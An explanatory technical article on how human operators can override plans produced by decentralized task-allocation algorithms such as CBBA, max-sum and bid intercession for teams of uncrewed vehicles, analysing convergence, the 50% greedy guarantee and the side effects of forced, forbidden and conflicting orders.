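# Operator changes to plans made by task-allocation algorithms for uncrewed vehicles

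## How a task-allocation algorithm builds its plan, and what it assumes

A task-allocation algorithm, or planner, is a program that assigns tasks to the vehicles in a team to maximize a numerical score. Before the mission, its designers decide how to calculate the score from things they can measure and expect to matter, such as distance, fuel, the value of a task and how soon a vehicle can reach it. Engineers have developed these planners for uncrewed aircraft, ground robots, boats and satellites, for work including surveillance, search and rescue, and tracking objects in orbit.

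Often one operator supervises the whole team of vehicles without steering them. The planner proposes which vehicle does what, and the operator follows the mission on a map, approves plans and occasionally changes one. An override is any change an operator makes to a plan the algorithm has produced. An override can be the right decision even if it lowers the planner's score, because the operator may know something the score leaves out, such as that a road is blocked. It can also be a mistake or have side effects. After a change to one vehicle's task, a property that the algorithm's designers proved about its plans may no longer hold, or other vehicles may move when the operator did not intend them to. Whether an override has these side effects depends on how the planner arrived at the plan.

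*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes a typical arrangement, tested in an experiment where one operator supervised three uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed, and an uncrewed boat. The team searched an area for moving targets, tracked the ones it found and attacked those the operator had confirmed as hostile. The operator chose which tasks belonged in the plan and how urgent they were, and the planner chose which vehicle did each task and in what order. The planner could plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second, whereas people, by the same account, need minutes or hours for such resource-allocation problems. Cummings and colleagues also call such planners brittle, because they may be unable to respond to events that emerge during the mission.

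The planner in that experiment was the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How introduced in 2009. CBBA is decentralized. Each vehicle runs its own copy, bids for tasks and exchanges messages with the others to agree on the winners, so planning can continue when the link to the ground station is lost. Much of the work on operator changes builds on CBBA, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes it as a cornerstone of the field.

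### The problem the planner has to solve

Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, state the problem in the form that most of the CBBA literature uses. There are $N_u$ vehicles and $N_t$ tasks, and no vehicle may take more than $L_t$ tasks. The planner looks for

$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{N_u} \sum_{j=1}^{N_t} c_{ij}(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{p}_i)\, x_{ij}$$

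subject to

$$\sum_{j} x_{ij} \le L_t \;\; \text{for every vehicle } i, \qquad \sum_{i} x_{ij} \le 1 \;\; \text{for every task } j, \qquad x_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The variable $x_{ij}$ equals 1 if vehicle $i$ gets task $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{x}_i$ collects these values for one vehicle. The path $\mathbf{p}_i$ lists the vehicle's tasks in the order it will do them. The term $c_{ij}$ is the amount task $j$ contributes to the score of vehicle $i$. It can depend on the whole path, since a task uses less fuel if the vehicle is already passing nearby. The middle constraint makes the plan conflict-free, meaning that no two vehicles get the same task.

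Versions differ on whether the team must take on every task it has room for. Guillet and colleagues count an assignment as complete only when the team has taken as many tasks as it can hold. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues, 2011) does not require this, and a task may stay unassigned if no team member can do it.

Finding an exact solution is impractical for all but small cases. There are about a billion ways to assign ten tasks to four vehicles, counting the order in which each vehicle does its tasks. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. CBBA runs in polynomial time because it builds a single plan bid by bid instead of searching through the possible plans.

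### Bundle building

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle independently lists the tasks it plans to do. It keeps this list in two orders. The bundle holds the tasks in the order the vehicle added them, and the path holds the same tasks in the order it will do them. If a drone first adds a distant task and then one on the way there, the distant task comes first in its bundle and last in its path.

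For each task that it does not yet hold, the vehicle tries out every position in its current path and keeps the position that gives the highest score. Its bid is the amount by which its own score would rise:

$$c_{ij} = \max_{n} \; S_i(\mathbf{p}_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(\mathbf{p}_i),$$

where $S_i(\mathbf{p}_i)$ is the score of the present path and $\mathbf{p}_i \oplus_n j$ is that path with task $j$ inserted at position $n$. The vehicle also keeps a record of the highest bid it has received for each task, together with the vehicle that placed it. It sets aside every task on which it cannot beat the recorded bid. From the rest it takes the task with its own highest bid, adds it to the end of the bundle and to the best position in the path, and enters itself in the record as the winner. Then it computes all its bids afresh, since the path has changed, and repeats the procedure until the bundle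 is full or there is nothing left that it can win.

The vehicles exchange no messages while they do this, so several of them may claim the same task.

### Agreement on the winners

In the second phase, each vehicle sends its neighbors in the network three lists: the highest bid it has recorded for each task, the winner of each task, and the time of its latest information about each vehicle. The receiver compares these lists with its own using a fixed table of rules, which generally favor the higher bid and the more recent information. A vehicle that finds a higher bid on one of its tasks gives up that task and any tasks it added afterwards, then returns to bundle building with the updated record.

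The vehicles repeat the two phases until the bids stop changing. *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that stops when the agreement phase has run for more than twice the network diameter without any change. The diameter $D$ is the number of links a message must cross between the two vehicles farthest apart in the network. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2018) puts the total number of communication rounds on the order of $N_t D$.

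Messages stay short because they contain only bids and winners. As Cummings and colleagues point out, a vehicle needs to know how much the others value a task, but not their positions or planned routes. The vehicles also don't have to agree on the state of the world, which Whitten and colleagues give as the reason CBBA reaches a conflict-free plan even when the vehicles hold inconsistent information. However, a vehicle with an outdated position for a target still bids on equal terms with the others, and someone inspecting the finished plan can't tell from it that the bid was based on outdated information.

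### Three vehicles and three tasks

A small example shows the procedure at work. Vehicles A, B and C each do exactly one task, and their scores are as follows.

| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In the first round, each vehicle bids on the task it values most. A bids 10 on task 1, B bids 9 on task 1 and C bids 8 on task 3. The vehicles then exchange messages, and B loses task 1 to A's higher bid. B returns to bundle building. Its bid of 4 on task 3 would not beat C's 8, so it takes task 2, which has no other bidder, for 1 point. No vehicle can now beat a recorded bid, so the plan is for A to do task 1, B to do task 2 and C to do task 3, with a total score of 10 + 1 + 8 = 19.

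The best plan scores 26. It gives task 2 to A, task 1 to B and task 3 to C, for 9 + 9 + 8. Compared with CBBA's plan, A loses 1 point by moving from task 1 to task 2, and B gains 8 by moving the other way. CBBA misses this exchange because A has already won the task on which its bid is highest, and because the bids don't show that B has no good second choice. Every vehicle has computed its score correctly and every message has arrived, so the shortfall of 7 points comes from the method itself. A change by an operator therefore does not always lower the planner's score.

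### Diminishing marginal gain

The example leaves out a complication, since a vehicle with only one task never has to ask what a second one would be worth. Once vehicles hold several tasks, CBBA's guarantees rest on a condition named diminishing marginal gain: a task never becomes worth more to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on other tasks. If $c_{ij}(\mathbf{b}_i)$ is the bid of vehicle $i$ on task $j$ when it holds the bundle $\mathbf{b}_i$, the condition is

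$$c_{ij}(\mathbf{b}_i) \;\ge\; c_{ij}(\mathbf{b}_i \oplus_{\text{end}} k) \quad \text{for every other task } k,$$

where $\mathbf{b}_i \oplus_{\text{end}} k$ is the bundle with task $k$ added at the end. Mathematicians study the general form of this property under the name submodularity.

Some ordinary scores violate it. Johnson and colleagues consider a score that pays a fixed reward for each task and subtracts a fuel penalty for the extra distance. Say the reward is 100 and each extra kilometer subtracts one point. A vehicle has one task 40 km away and another 42 km away, and the two tasks are 5 km apart. With an empty path, the vehicle bids 60 on the nearer task and would bid 58 on the other. Once it holds the nearer task, its bid on the other rises to 95, because reaching it adds only 5 km.

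Bids that rise in this way can keep the vehicles from ever agreeing. In the smallest case that Johnson and colleagues construct, two vehicles compete for two tasks. Vehicle 1 bids $T$ on task 1 and then, because it holds task 1, slightly more than $T$ on task 2. Vehicle 2 does the same with the tasks in the opposite order. When they exchange bids, each vehicle has been outbid on its first task. It drops that task and also its bid on the second, which depended on holding the first. Both vehicles now hold nothing, so they place the same bids again and the cycle repeats forever. Such cycles can involve any number of vehicles and tasks, and Johnson and colleagues see no simple way to detect and stop them.

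One remedy is to change the score so that it satisfies the condition, for instance by measuring every distance from the vehicle's starting point. The bid on the farther task then stays at 58. The vehicles reach agreement, but the score no longer registers that the two tasks are close together, which was the best reason to give both to one vehicle. Johnson and colleagues propose a different remedy, bid warping. A vehicle goes on ranking tasks by their true gain, but it never sends out a bid higher than the lowest one already in its bundle:

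$$\bar{c}_{ij} = \min(c_{ij}, \; \bar{c}_{ik}) \quad \text{over all tasks } k \text{ in the bundle}.$$

In the example, the vehicle still ranks the farther task at 95 but announces a bid of 60. The other vehicles see bids that could have come from a score with diminishing gains, so the algorithm converges. Its performance guarantee then applies to this apparent score, not to the one the designers wrote. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the method to satellites because a score based on the coverage of observation tasks is not strictly submodular.

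### The greedy plan and the 50% guarantee

Under diminishing marginal gain, CBBA produces the greedy plan, which a central computer with all the scores could work out in advance. The computer would assign the task with the highest bid in the team to the vehicle that made that bid, recompute that vehicle's other bids, and repeat until no tasks were left. In the three-vehicle example, it would assign task 1 to A for a bid of 10, then task 3 to C for 8, and finally task 2 to B for 1, which is the plan the vehicles reached by exchanging messages.

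Choi and his coauthors proved that this always happens, and Buckman and colleagues retrace the argument. The highest bid in the team cannot lose, because no other vehicle can match it now and, with diminishing gains, no vehicle's bid on that task will rise above it later. Once the bid has reached every vehicle, they all have the same entry for that task and keep it. The same reasoning then applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks, and so on. After a number of rounds proportional to $nD$, the vehicles permanently agree on the first $n$ tasks of the greedy plan.

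The greedy plan in turn scores at least half as much as the best possible plan. The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with one task per vehicle. Any pair in the best plan, say B with task 1, was available until the greedy procedure chose a pair that used B or task 1, so the chosen pair must have scored at least as much. Each greedy pair uses one vehicle and one task, so it can rule out at most two pairs of the best plan, neither of which scores more than it does. Added up over all pairs, the best plan can therefore score at most twice as much as the greedy one. In the example, A with task 1, at 10 points, rules out A with task 2 and B with task 1, at 9 points each.

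If vehicles can take any number of tasks and an extra task never lowers a vehicle's score, diminishing gain ensures that the greedy plan scores at least half as much as the best plan. If every vehicle keeps its greedy tasks and adds the ones it has in the best plan, the total score is at least that of the best plan. Each added task was won in the greedy plan by another vehicle, whose bid was at least as high as the vehicle now adding it could have offered at the time. Because gains diminish, the task is worth no more to that vehicle now than it was then. The added tasks therefore raise the total by at most the sum of the winning bids, which is the greedy plan's own score.

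Even with two vehicles, a greedy plan can earn little more than half the best plan's score. If vehicle A scores 10 on the first task and 9.9 on the second, while B scores 9.9 and 0, the greedy plan earns 10 points and the best plan earns 19.8. Greedy plans do better in most missions. Whitten and colleagues give the guaranteed 50% but report over 90% in simulations, and the plan in the three-vehicle example earns 19 out of 26, or 73%. The guarantee holds for every set of scores that meets the conditions, whereas the 90% figure comes from missions that the algorithm's developers chose to simulate. An operator cannot use either figure to work out how close the plan on the screen is to the best one.

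### What the algorithm takes for granted

The procedure and its proofs rest on six assumptions:

- The score holds everything that matters to the mission.
- Gains diminish as a vehicle takes on more tasks.
- A vehicle's score depends only on its own path.
- Every bid comes from that score.
- The tasks stay fixed while the vehicles agree.
- The network is connected, so that news of every bid can reach every vehicle.

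Operators have most reason to doubt the assumption that the score is complete. Guillet and colleagues state that the allocation process considers only the factors in its model. In their earthquake example, a ground robot and two drones bid to deliver medical supplies to survivors in a building. The ground robot wins with a bid of 10 against 8 and 6 because it is closest. But the operator knows that aftershocks have left the building unstable, which makes the robot's weight a danger. The operator has also seen a fallen power line on the robot's route that the sensors missed. These are unmodeled factors, which affect the mission but appear in neither the score nor the constraints. Comparing the three bids therefore could not reveal them.

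Designers could add more factors, but Guillet and colleagues argue that each addition requires more data and computation and can delay decisions as the team grows. Some omissions are therefore deliberate. The planner in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues did not account for uncertainty about the vehicles' condition or capabilities, or about whether they would carry out a task as planned. It had no way to represent, for example, an operator's suspicion that a vehicle's sensor was failing. Even a score that includes every relevant factor can fail to match its purpose. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states that the 50% guarantee applies only to problems that maximize a sum, and reports that the usual CBBA scores do not inherently match the goal of minimizing total distance traveled.

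The assumption that a vehicle's score depends only on its own path fails when tasks depend on one another. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (Perone and Hays, 2026) applies a modified CBBA to satellites that watch nearby objects and share their measurements. When one satellite observes an object, the uncertainty about that object falls for all of them, so another satellite's plan to look at it loses value. Perone and Hays handle this by planning only a few observations ahead and replanning after every observation. This limits how far the values can drift from those in the plan, but the assumption still does not hold. On military missions, the dependence often comes from rules of engagement. Whitten and colleagues list rules under which one task requires another, excludes it, or has to start before or after it. Unmodified CBBA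 cannot enforce any of these rules, but it can handle limits on a single vehicle or task: which vehicles can do a task, the time window in which a task must start, and basic vehicle dynamics such as a maximum speed.

The proof that CBBA arrives at the greedy plan assumes that every bid comes from the score and is a true measure of what the team gains. The vehicles may still agree when bids come from another source, such as an operator bidding on a vehicle's behalf in the bid intercession method of Guillet and colleagues. However, the plan is then greedy with respect to those bids, and the 50% guarantee does not apply to its score.

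CBBA also assumes that the full set of tasks is known when it starts. Buckman and colleagues write that the standard response to a late task is to rerun the whole algorithm. Even a single new task then takes the full run of about $N_t D$ rounds, and the team discards a plan it had already agreed on. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* lists tasks that appear or change during a mission among the main difficulties in applying CBBA. How much this matters depends on the size of the problem. A team that plans for ten tasks in under a second will seldom have a new task arrive while it is planning. For the large satellite constellations in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations*, waiting until messages stopped arriving left too little computation time for scheduling.

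The algorithm assumes that messages get through, though the vehicles need not all be in direct contact, since neighbors pass messages on. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six decentralized planners on simulated robots that had to visit a set of targets while the network lost messages. One planner was an asynchronous variant of CBBA, in which the robots do not wait for one another between rounds. When the robots planned ten targets before setting out, this variant became unreliable in some conditions as communication degraded, while two planners built on other principles produced reliable allocations in every condition tested. Lott and Honary also cite earlier tests of the variant in which lost messages led to duplicate assignments and unassigned tasks. The original algorithm may fail differently, but an operator's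 change has to travel over the same sort of links, and a vehicle that has not received it will go on bidding as before.

### The kinds of override

Operators can change a plan in five main ways, and these differ in how far they depart from what the algorithm assumes.

The mildest change an operator can make is to forbid one vehicle from doing one task. CBBA already allows this through a compatibility matrix, described by Whitten and colleagues, with one entry for each vehicle-task pair. A zero means that the vehicle may not do the task. Its bid for that task stays at zero whatever else it takes on, so gains still diminish and the vehicles reach the greedy plan for the problem without the forbidden pair.

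The matrix can forbid a pair, but it has no entry for forcing one, that is, for fixing one task to one vehicle. A positive entry permits a vehicle to do a task but does not require it to. Forbidding the task to every other vehicle does not always force the pair either. Suppose the operator in the three-vehicle example wants A to do task 2 and so bars B and C from it. A still bids 10 on task 1 and wins it, B has nothing it can win, and task 2 goes undone. To force the pair, the operator has to displace A's bid on task 1.

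Changes to a task's priority affect the plan through the score. When an operator raises a task's value by a fixed amount, every vehicle's bid on it rises equally, and diminishing gain still holds. But the plan can change more than the operator intended. In the example, adding two points to task 2 raises A's bid on it to 11, which makes it A's highest bid. Task 1 then goes to B, and the two vehicles have swapped tasks although the operator named neither of them.

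Operators in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues could set priorities of this kind. They could also add tasks by marking an area for the vehicles to search and giving it a priority and a time window. A time window alone causes no problem because it concerns only one task. But a rule that ties the timing of one task to another, or requires two tasks to go ahead together, makes the value of one vehicle's work depend on what another vehicle does.

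| Kind of override | In the three-vehicle example | Assumption it touches | Place in unmodified CBBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pair | A must do task 2 | Every bid comes from the score | None: the compatibility matrix can permit or forbid a pair but cannot require it |
| Forbidden pair | A may not do task 1 | The score holds everything that matters | A zero in the compatibility matrix |
| Inserted task | A task 4 appears after the vehicles have agreed | The tasks stay fixed while the vehicles agree | A new round of bidding, on the new task alone or on all tasks |
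| New timing or pairing rule | Task 3 may start only after task 1 has ended | A vehicle's score depends only on its own path | None for rules between tasks; a time window for a single task |
| Changed priorities | Task 2 is worth two points more to every vehicle | The score holds everything that matters | A change to the score, followed by new bids |

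## Entering a forced assignment into the algorithm

An operator could force an assignment by radioing the vehicle directly, bypassing the planner. In the three-vehicle example, where A does task 1 and B does task 2, suppose the operator tells A to do task 2. The team's records still list A as the winner of task 1 and B as the winner of task 2, so both vehicles head for task 2 and no vehicle does task 1. To avoid this, the operator has to enter the order into the planner in a form that its procedure for choosing winners can process. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of drone dispatch with language models, likewise argues that when coordination relies on machine learning, the auction or consensus protocol should still enforce the final decision on who owns a task.

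Researchers have developed three ways to enter an operator's order. The program can limit the vehicle's options to one task, the operator can place a bid that outranks the vehicle's own, or the operator can submit a request that the planner may refuse. The developers tested all three on simulated vehicles, and their papers do not cover the command software now used by armed forces or rescue teams.

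### Cutting the vehicle's options

Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues (2015), in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, restricted options in a control station for six simulated drones. Their planner was max-sum, a decentralized algorithm that works on a graph and holds no auction. The graph has a node for each vehicle and a node for each task, and a link joins a vehicle to every task it could do. Messages pass along the links in both directions:

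$$r_{j \to i}(a_i) = \max_{\text{others' choices}} \Big[\, U_j + \sum_{k \neq i} q_{k \to j}(a_k) \Big], \qquad q_{i \to j}(a_i) = \alpha_{ij} + \sum_{k \neq j} r_{k \to i}(a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is a task that vehicle $i$ might choose, and $U_j$ is the value of task $j$ given the choices of the vehicles linked to it. The constant $\alpha_{ij}$ keeps the values in a message centered on zero. The message $r_{j \to i}$ from a task to a vehicle lists, for each of the vehicle's options, the best total that the vehicles on the far side of that task could reach. The message $q_{i \to j}$ from a vehicle to a task is the sum of the messages the vehicle has received from its other tasks. Finally, each vehicle sums its incoming messages for each option and picks the option with the highest total.

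If the graph has no loops, these totals are exact. Otherwise they are approximations, which are usually good according to Ramchurn and colleagues' review of earlier work. The computation needed for the most demanding step grows exponentially with a node's number of neighbors, which is normally far smaller than the number of team members. In their system, a task's value depends on travel time, priority and how well the drone suits the task.

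To give an order, the operator clicks on a drone and then on a task. The program reduces the drone's set of options $D_i$ to $\{j\}$, which deletes every link from that drone except the one to task $j$. The drone now has a total for only one task, so it takes that task. The other drones exchange new messages across the smaller graph and choose their tasks with the forced assignment fixed. Ramchurn and colleagues designed this for cases where max-sum sends drone A to point X, B to Y and C to Z, and the operator wants A at Y without working out where B and C should go.

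In max-sum, a vehicle with only one task on its list takes that task because every vehicle must choose from its list, but in an auction such as CBBA, the vehicle must still outbid the others. If the operator in the three-vehicle example bars A from everything except task 3, A bids 2, C bids 8 and C gets the task. To force the assignment through CBBA's compatibility matrix, the operator must also bar B and C from task 3. A then wins task 3 as long as its bid is above zero.

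Restriction has the advantage that all the remaining bids are still true. CBBA solves the smaller problem by its usual method, so under diminishing marginal gain the plan scores at least half as much as the best plan that obeys the same restrictions. The disadvantage, when vehicles can hold several tasks, is that a vehicle restricted to one task cannot do any others. The operator can avoid this by barring only the other vehicles from the task. The chosen vehicle will then add the task unless its bundle fills up with more valuable ones first.

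### Outranking the vehicle's bid

Guillet and colleagues note that in ordinary CBBA, an operator with better information can use it only by taking back control of the robots. Bid intercession lets the operator bid on a robot's behalf during the auction. Every participant has a fixed priority level, in their example 0 for the robots and 1 for the operator. Besides its usual lists, each robot keeps two tables with an entry for every robot-task pair. One table holds the bid in force, and the other holds the priority of whoever placed it.

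When a bid $w$ with priority $q$ arrives for a pair that already has a bid $v$ with priority $p$, the robot merges them by this rule:

$$(v, p) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (w, q) & \text{if } q > p \text{ and } w \neq 0, \\ (v, p) & \text{if } q < p, \\ \text{apply a tie-breaker} & \text{if } q = p. \end{cases}$$

In the earthquake example, ground robot A has won the delivery with a bid of 10, and the operator wants drone B, which bid 6, to go instead. The operator bids 11 for B at priority 1 and sends this bid to any robot in the team, and it spreads with the ordinary CBBA messages. Once it arrives, B goes through these steps:

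1. B works out how much each task outside its bundle would add to its own score. For the delivery, the result is still 6.
2. It merges these numbers into its table at priority 0. The 6 cannot replace the operator's 11.
3. It compares the table with the highest bids on record. Since 11 beats A's 10, B may claim the delivery.
4. Among the tasks it may claim, B picks the one with the highest entry in the table and adds it to the end of its bundle.
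5. It inserts the task into its path at the position that its own score favors, and records itself as the winner with a bid of 11.

When A receives the higher bid, it gives up the delivery as it would in ordinary CBBA. The one new rule in the agreement phase is that a robot that receives a higher-priority bid on a task it already holds drops that task and every later one in its bundle. Without this rule, a robot whose bid the operator had lowered would keep the task because of its old bid.

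| Situation | Bid for A (priority) | Bid for B (priority) | Bid for C (priority) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 10 (0) | 6 (0) | 8 (0) | A |
| Operator bids 11 for B | 10 (0) | 11 (1) | 8 (0) | B |
| Operator multiplies both drones' bids by ten | 10 (0) | 60 (1) | 80 (1) | C |

Priority determines which bid counts for a given robot and task, but it doesn't affect which robot wins the task. If the operator had bid 9 for B, that bid would have replaced B's 6 and still lost to A's 10. A bid of 11 would win at first, but A's bid could rise above it as A moves closer. To make sure the assignment holds, the operator therefore has to bid far more than any robot could, as the simulated operator did in Guillet and colleagues' tests.

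Smaller changes can influence the auction without dictating the result. In the last row of the table, the operator wants a drone to make the delivery but lets the drones decide which one. Guillet and colleagues suggest that the operator repeat the multiplication every time the robots update their bids. Their merging rule makes this difficult because, once the operator has bid for B, the shared table can hold only the operator's number, and B's newly computed bid is lost at the second step. The operator's station would need a separate report of the robots' own bids, both to repeat the multiplication and to work out how much worse the order makes the plan.

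The added tables make messages longer. The simulated missions had 4 robots and 50 tasks. At that size, a robot in ordinary CBBA sends 104 numbers per message: 50 bids, 50 winners and 4 timestamps of last contact. The two tables add 200 numbers each, which makes a full message almost five times as long. The extra length hardly matters on a good network, but it could matter on a poor one, where operators may still need to give orders.

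### Full bundles, zero bids and missing skills

In the pseudocode that Guillet and colleagues published, a robot adds tasks only while its bundle holds fewer than $L_t$ tasks, so an operator's order may not take effect immediately. If B's bundle is full when the order arrives, B stores the bid of 11 but does not compare it with A's 10, and A keeps the delivery until B finishes or loses one of its tasks. The accompanying text instead lets a robot add tasks as long as its bundle is shorter than the list of available tasks. Under that condition, B could take the delivery but might then exceed its task limit.

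One way to make room is to have B rebuild its bundle. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) describe a version of CBBA in which a single vehicle can drop its whole bundle and start again without making the rest of the team replan. They designed this for a vehicle that suddenly learns something important about its surroundings, such as a new task nearby. If an order also triggered such a restart, B would weigh the raised bid along with its other options. The bid would have to be high enough for B to choose the delivery before the bundle filled up again, and B might lose some of its former tasks.

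Forbidding a task is less straightforward. A robot cannot win with a bid of zero, but an operator who enters a zero bid for A may still fail to keep it away from the building. The merging rule ignores zero bids, presumably because zero also means that there is no bid. The rule for dropping tasks, as printed, checks that the priority is not zero but does not check the bid. If A followed these rules literally, it would drop the delivery when the operator's zero arrived but would not store the zero, so it would compute its own bid of 10 again and reclaim the task.

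A tiny positive bid, say 0.001, passes the merging rule. Robot A would then lose to any robot with a normal bid, but it would still take the delivery if no other robot bid on it. That is not good enough for an operator who fears that the robot's weight will bring the building down. A negative bid would work under the published rules, since it is not zero and can never beat an empty record. However, Guillet and colleagues do not propose this, and the scores in their problem are normally zero or higher, so it is safer to enter a prohibition in the compatibility matrix.

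The operator's bid can also assign a task to a robot that cannot do it. In the simulations, a robot without the skill for a task bids zero and so cannot win it. But if the operator places a positive bid for that robot, the operator's bid takes priority over the robot's zero. The robot then wins the task, and the capable robots stop competing for it. The simulated operator avoided this by bidding only for robots with the right skill, but the pseudocode does not check for this. A station could warn the operator whenever a robot's own bid is zero for a task the operator orders it to do.

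### Agreement without a guarantee of quality

Guillet and colleagues write that bid intercession doesn't affect CBBA's convergence, because it changes how robots score tasks but not the consensus mechanism. They offer no new proof and rely on the one that Choi, Brunet and How (2009) gave for the original algorithm in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. That proof also requires bids to have diminishing marginal gain, so a change in scoring could in principle stop it from applying.

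The claim holds for a fixed order. The operator's bid of 11 for B satisfies the condition because it stays at 11 whatever else B takes on. B's bids on other tasks still come from its own score, so they still have diminishing gains if they had them before the order. The original proof therefore still applies, as long as all robots break ties the same way.

The argument also requires that the bids stop changing for outside reasons. Each time an operator revises an order, part of the negotiation restarts. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues measured how quickly a team of eight vehicles with ten initial tasks recovered from a comparable disturbance, the arrival of new tasks. When a new task arrived every 0.2 seconds, each one set off about 50 messages, and messaging stopped again in under 0.1 seconds. With a new task every 0.05 seconds, messaging almost never stopped, though the number of messages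 did not keep growing.

A person who enters an order every few seconds is much slower than that, but a program that recomputes bids for a whole group of drones at every update might not be. The comparison is also rough, because a new task usually leaves existing bundles unchanged, while an order can make a vehicle drop several tasks that other vehicles then compete for.

The robots agree if they have recorded the same winners. As bid warping shows, they can agree even when the bids don't measure anything.

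Guillet and colleagues also state that their method maintains CBBA's solution quality. In their simulations, total travel stayed about the same as without an operator, but the 50% guarantee now applies only to the altered bids. Suppose vehicles A and B are both free and one task is left, for which A's true bid is 1 and B's is 100. If the operator bids 101 for A, the resulting plan is the best possible under the altered bids, with 101 points, but it earns only 1 of a possible 100 points under the planner's score. The operator may still be right to choose A, for example if B cannot reach the site.

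### Requests the planner may refuse

OPS-USERS, the system in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, handles operator changes as requests. Its ground station runs a centralized copy of the planner, which lets the operator try out a change before any vehicle receives it. A comparison screen displays three schedules: the current one, the planner's latest proposal, and a working version that the operator can edit. For each, it shows how much area the vehicles will search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they will do.

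To test a change, the operator drags an unassigned task into a triangle labeled "assign". The planner tries to build a schedule that includes the task, and the working schedule changes to match. The task pops back out of the triangle if the planner cannot fit it in, either because there is too little time or fuel or because the vehicles have room only for higher-priority tasks. The operator can then accept the working schedule, accept the planner's proposal or keep the present schedule.

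An impossible order fails on the screen while the operator is still looking at it, which is an advantage over raising a bid. However, all three causes produce the same pop-out, and the operator can do something about only one of them. Raising a task's priority may get it in, but OPS-USERS treats refueling times as hard constraints. The refusal can also be wrong if the planner's model is wrong. An operator who knows that a vehicle will use less fuel than the planner expects still cannot force the task through on this screen.

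OPS-USERS does not let the operator force an assignment either, since the planner still chooses the vehicle. Cummings and colleagues consider leaving this choice to the planner essential if one person is to supervise many vehicles. The vehicles can also swap tasks later, so the one shown next to a task in an approved plan may not be the one that does it. A designer could apply the same feasibility check to a vehicle-task pair by having the station test, before it sends the bid of 11, whether B can reach the building in time.

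Vehicles can also refuse a task. In *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024), a robot acting as auctioneer announces the winner of a task and waits for a reply of "accepted" or "declined". It closes the auction only after an acceptance. A robot may win several auctions at once, and its policy determines which tasks it takes on.

A reply of this kind would confirm that the operator's order had arrived. It would also let the vehicle report a problem with the order based on its latest condition, which the ground station may not have data on. Bid intercession has no such reply, so the operator learns that B has followed the order only when a record with B as the winner gets back to the operator.

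### Orders that leave the time and route open

A forced assignment determines which robot does a task, but not when, and operators often care just as much about the timing. In bid intercession, the robot's own score determines where the task goes in its path. B can win the delivery with a bid of 11 and then visit four other sites first because that route is shorter. When a robot rebuilds its bundle, its ordinary bid on a task drops if other work would make it late, and a faster robot can take over. The operator's bid remains at 11 however late B will be, so the task stays with B.

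Operators can tell whether a robot will arrive too late from the task's expected completion time, but not from the name next to the task. The control station of Ramchurn and colleagues displays completion times beside the map, so operators can check them before launching a plan. CBBA's time windows partly solve the problem, since the operator can set a latest starting time for the delivery. But a robot that would arrive too late bids zero, and, as with skills, raising its bid could override that zero.

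Operators may also care which route a drone takes. Ramchurn and colleagues give an example in which max-sum assigns a drone from the east to a task in the west, but the operator would prefer one from the south because the ground along its path is worth filming. Assigning the southern drone to the task does not ensure that it takes that path. Their interface therefore lets operators add waypoints on the way to a task, and some participants in their study created extra tasks to serve as waypoints.

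### Orders that conflict

Two people may control parts of the same team, and their orders can conflict even when each is reasonable. Ramchurn and colleagues model their system on the British emergency services, where "Silver" commanders allocate tasks and "Bronze" operators look after individual aircraft. A Bronze operator may call a drone home because the weather is turning, just after Silver has assigned it a task.

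What happens next depends on how the orders enter the planner:

- **Two vehicles, one task.** In max-sum, two drones that each have the same single option will both go, even if the task needs only one. In bid intercession, the robot with the higher bid goes. If Silver first bids 12 for C and then changes plan and bids 11 for B, C keeps the task, although the order for B is the more recent.
- **One vehicle, two tasks.** In max-sum, the program has to replace one restriction with the other, because a drone that must obey both has no options left. In bid intercession, a robot with room for both tasks takes both. If it has one place left, it takes the task with the higher bid.
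- **Two bids for the same vehicle and task.** The higher priority prevails in bid intercession. Giving Bronze priority 2 and Silver priority 1 would let Bronze lower a bid that Silver had raised. Between equal priorities, the tie-breaker decides.

Guillet and colleagues require robots to resolve ties systematically but do not specify how. The choice matters because a robot faces such a tie every time it recomputes its own bid. If the higher bid won, a robot's bids could never fall as its path filled up, and an operator could never lower an earlier bid. Favoring the newer bid avoids both problems but requires a reliable way to tell which bid is newer.

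None of these outcomes triggers a warning by itself. A station could detect them by marking every order in its list whose vehicle is not the winner in the team's record.

### Orders that reach only part of the team

If the operator's bid of 11 for B reaches A and C but not B, A and C store it, but neither can claim the delivery for B, because a robot building its bundle can enter only itself as a winner. B keeps bidding 6, so A keeps the delivery. The order has no effect, but the delivery is still assigned. If instead the network has split, with B and the operator on one side and A on the other, B claims the delivery with a bid of 11 while A still holds it with a bid of 10, and both robots set out.

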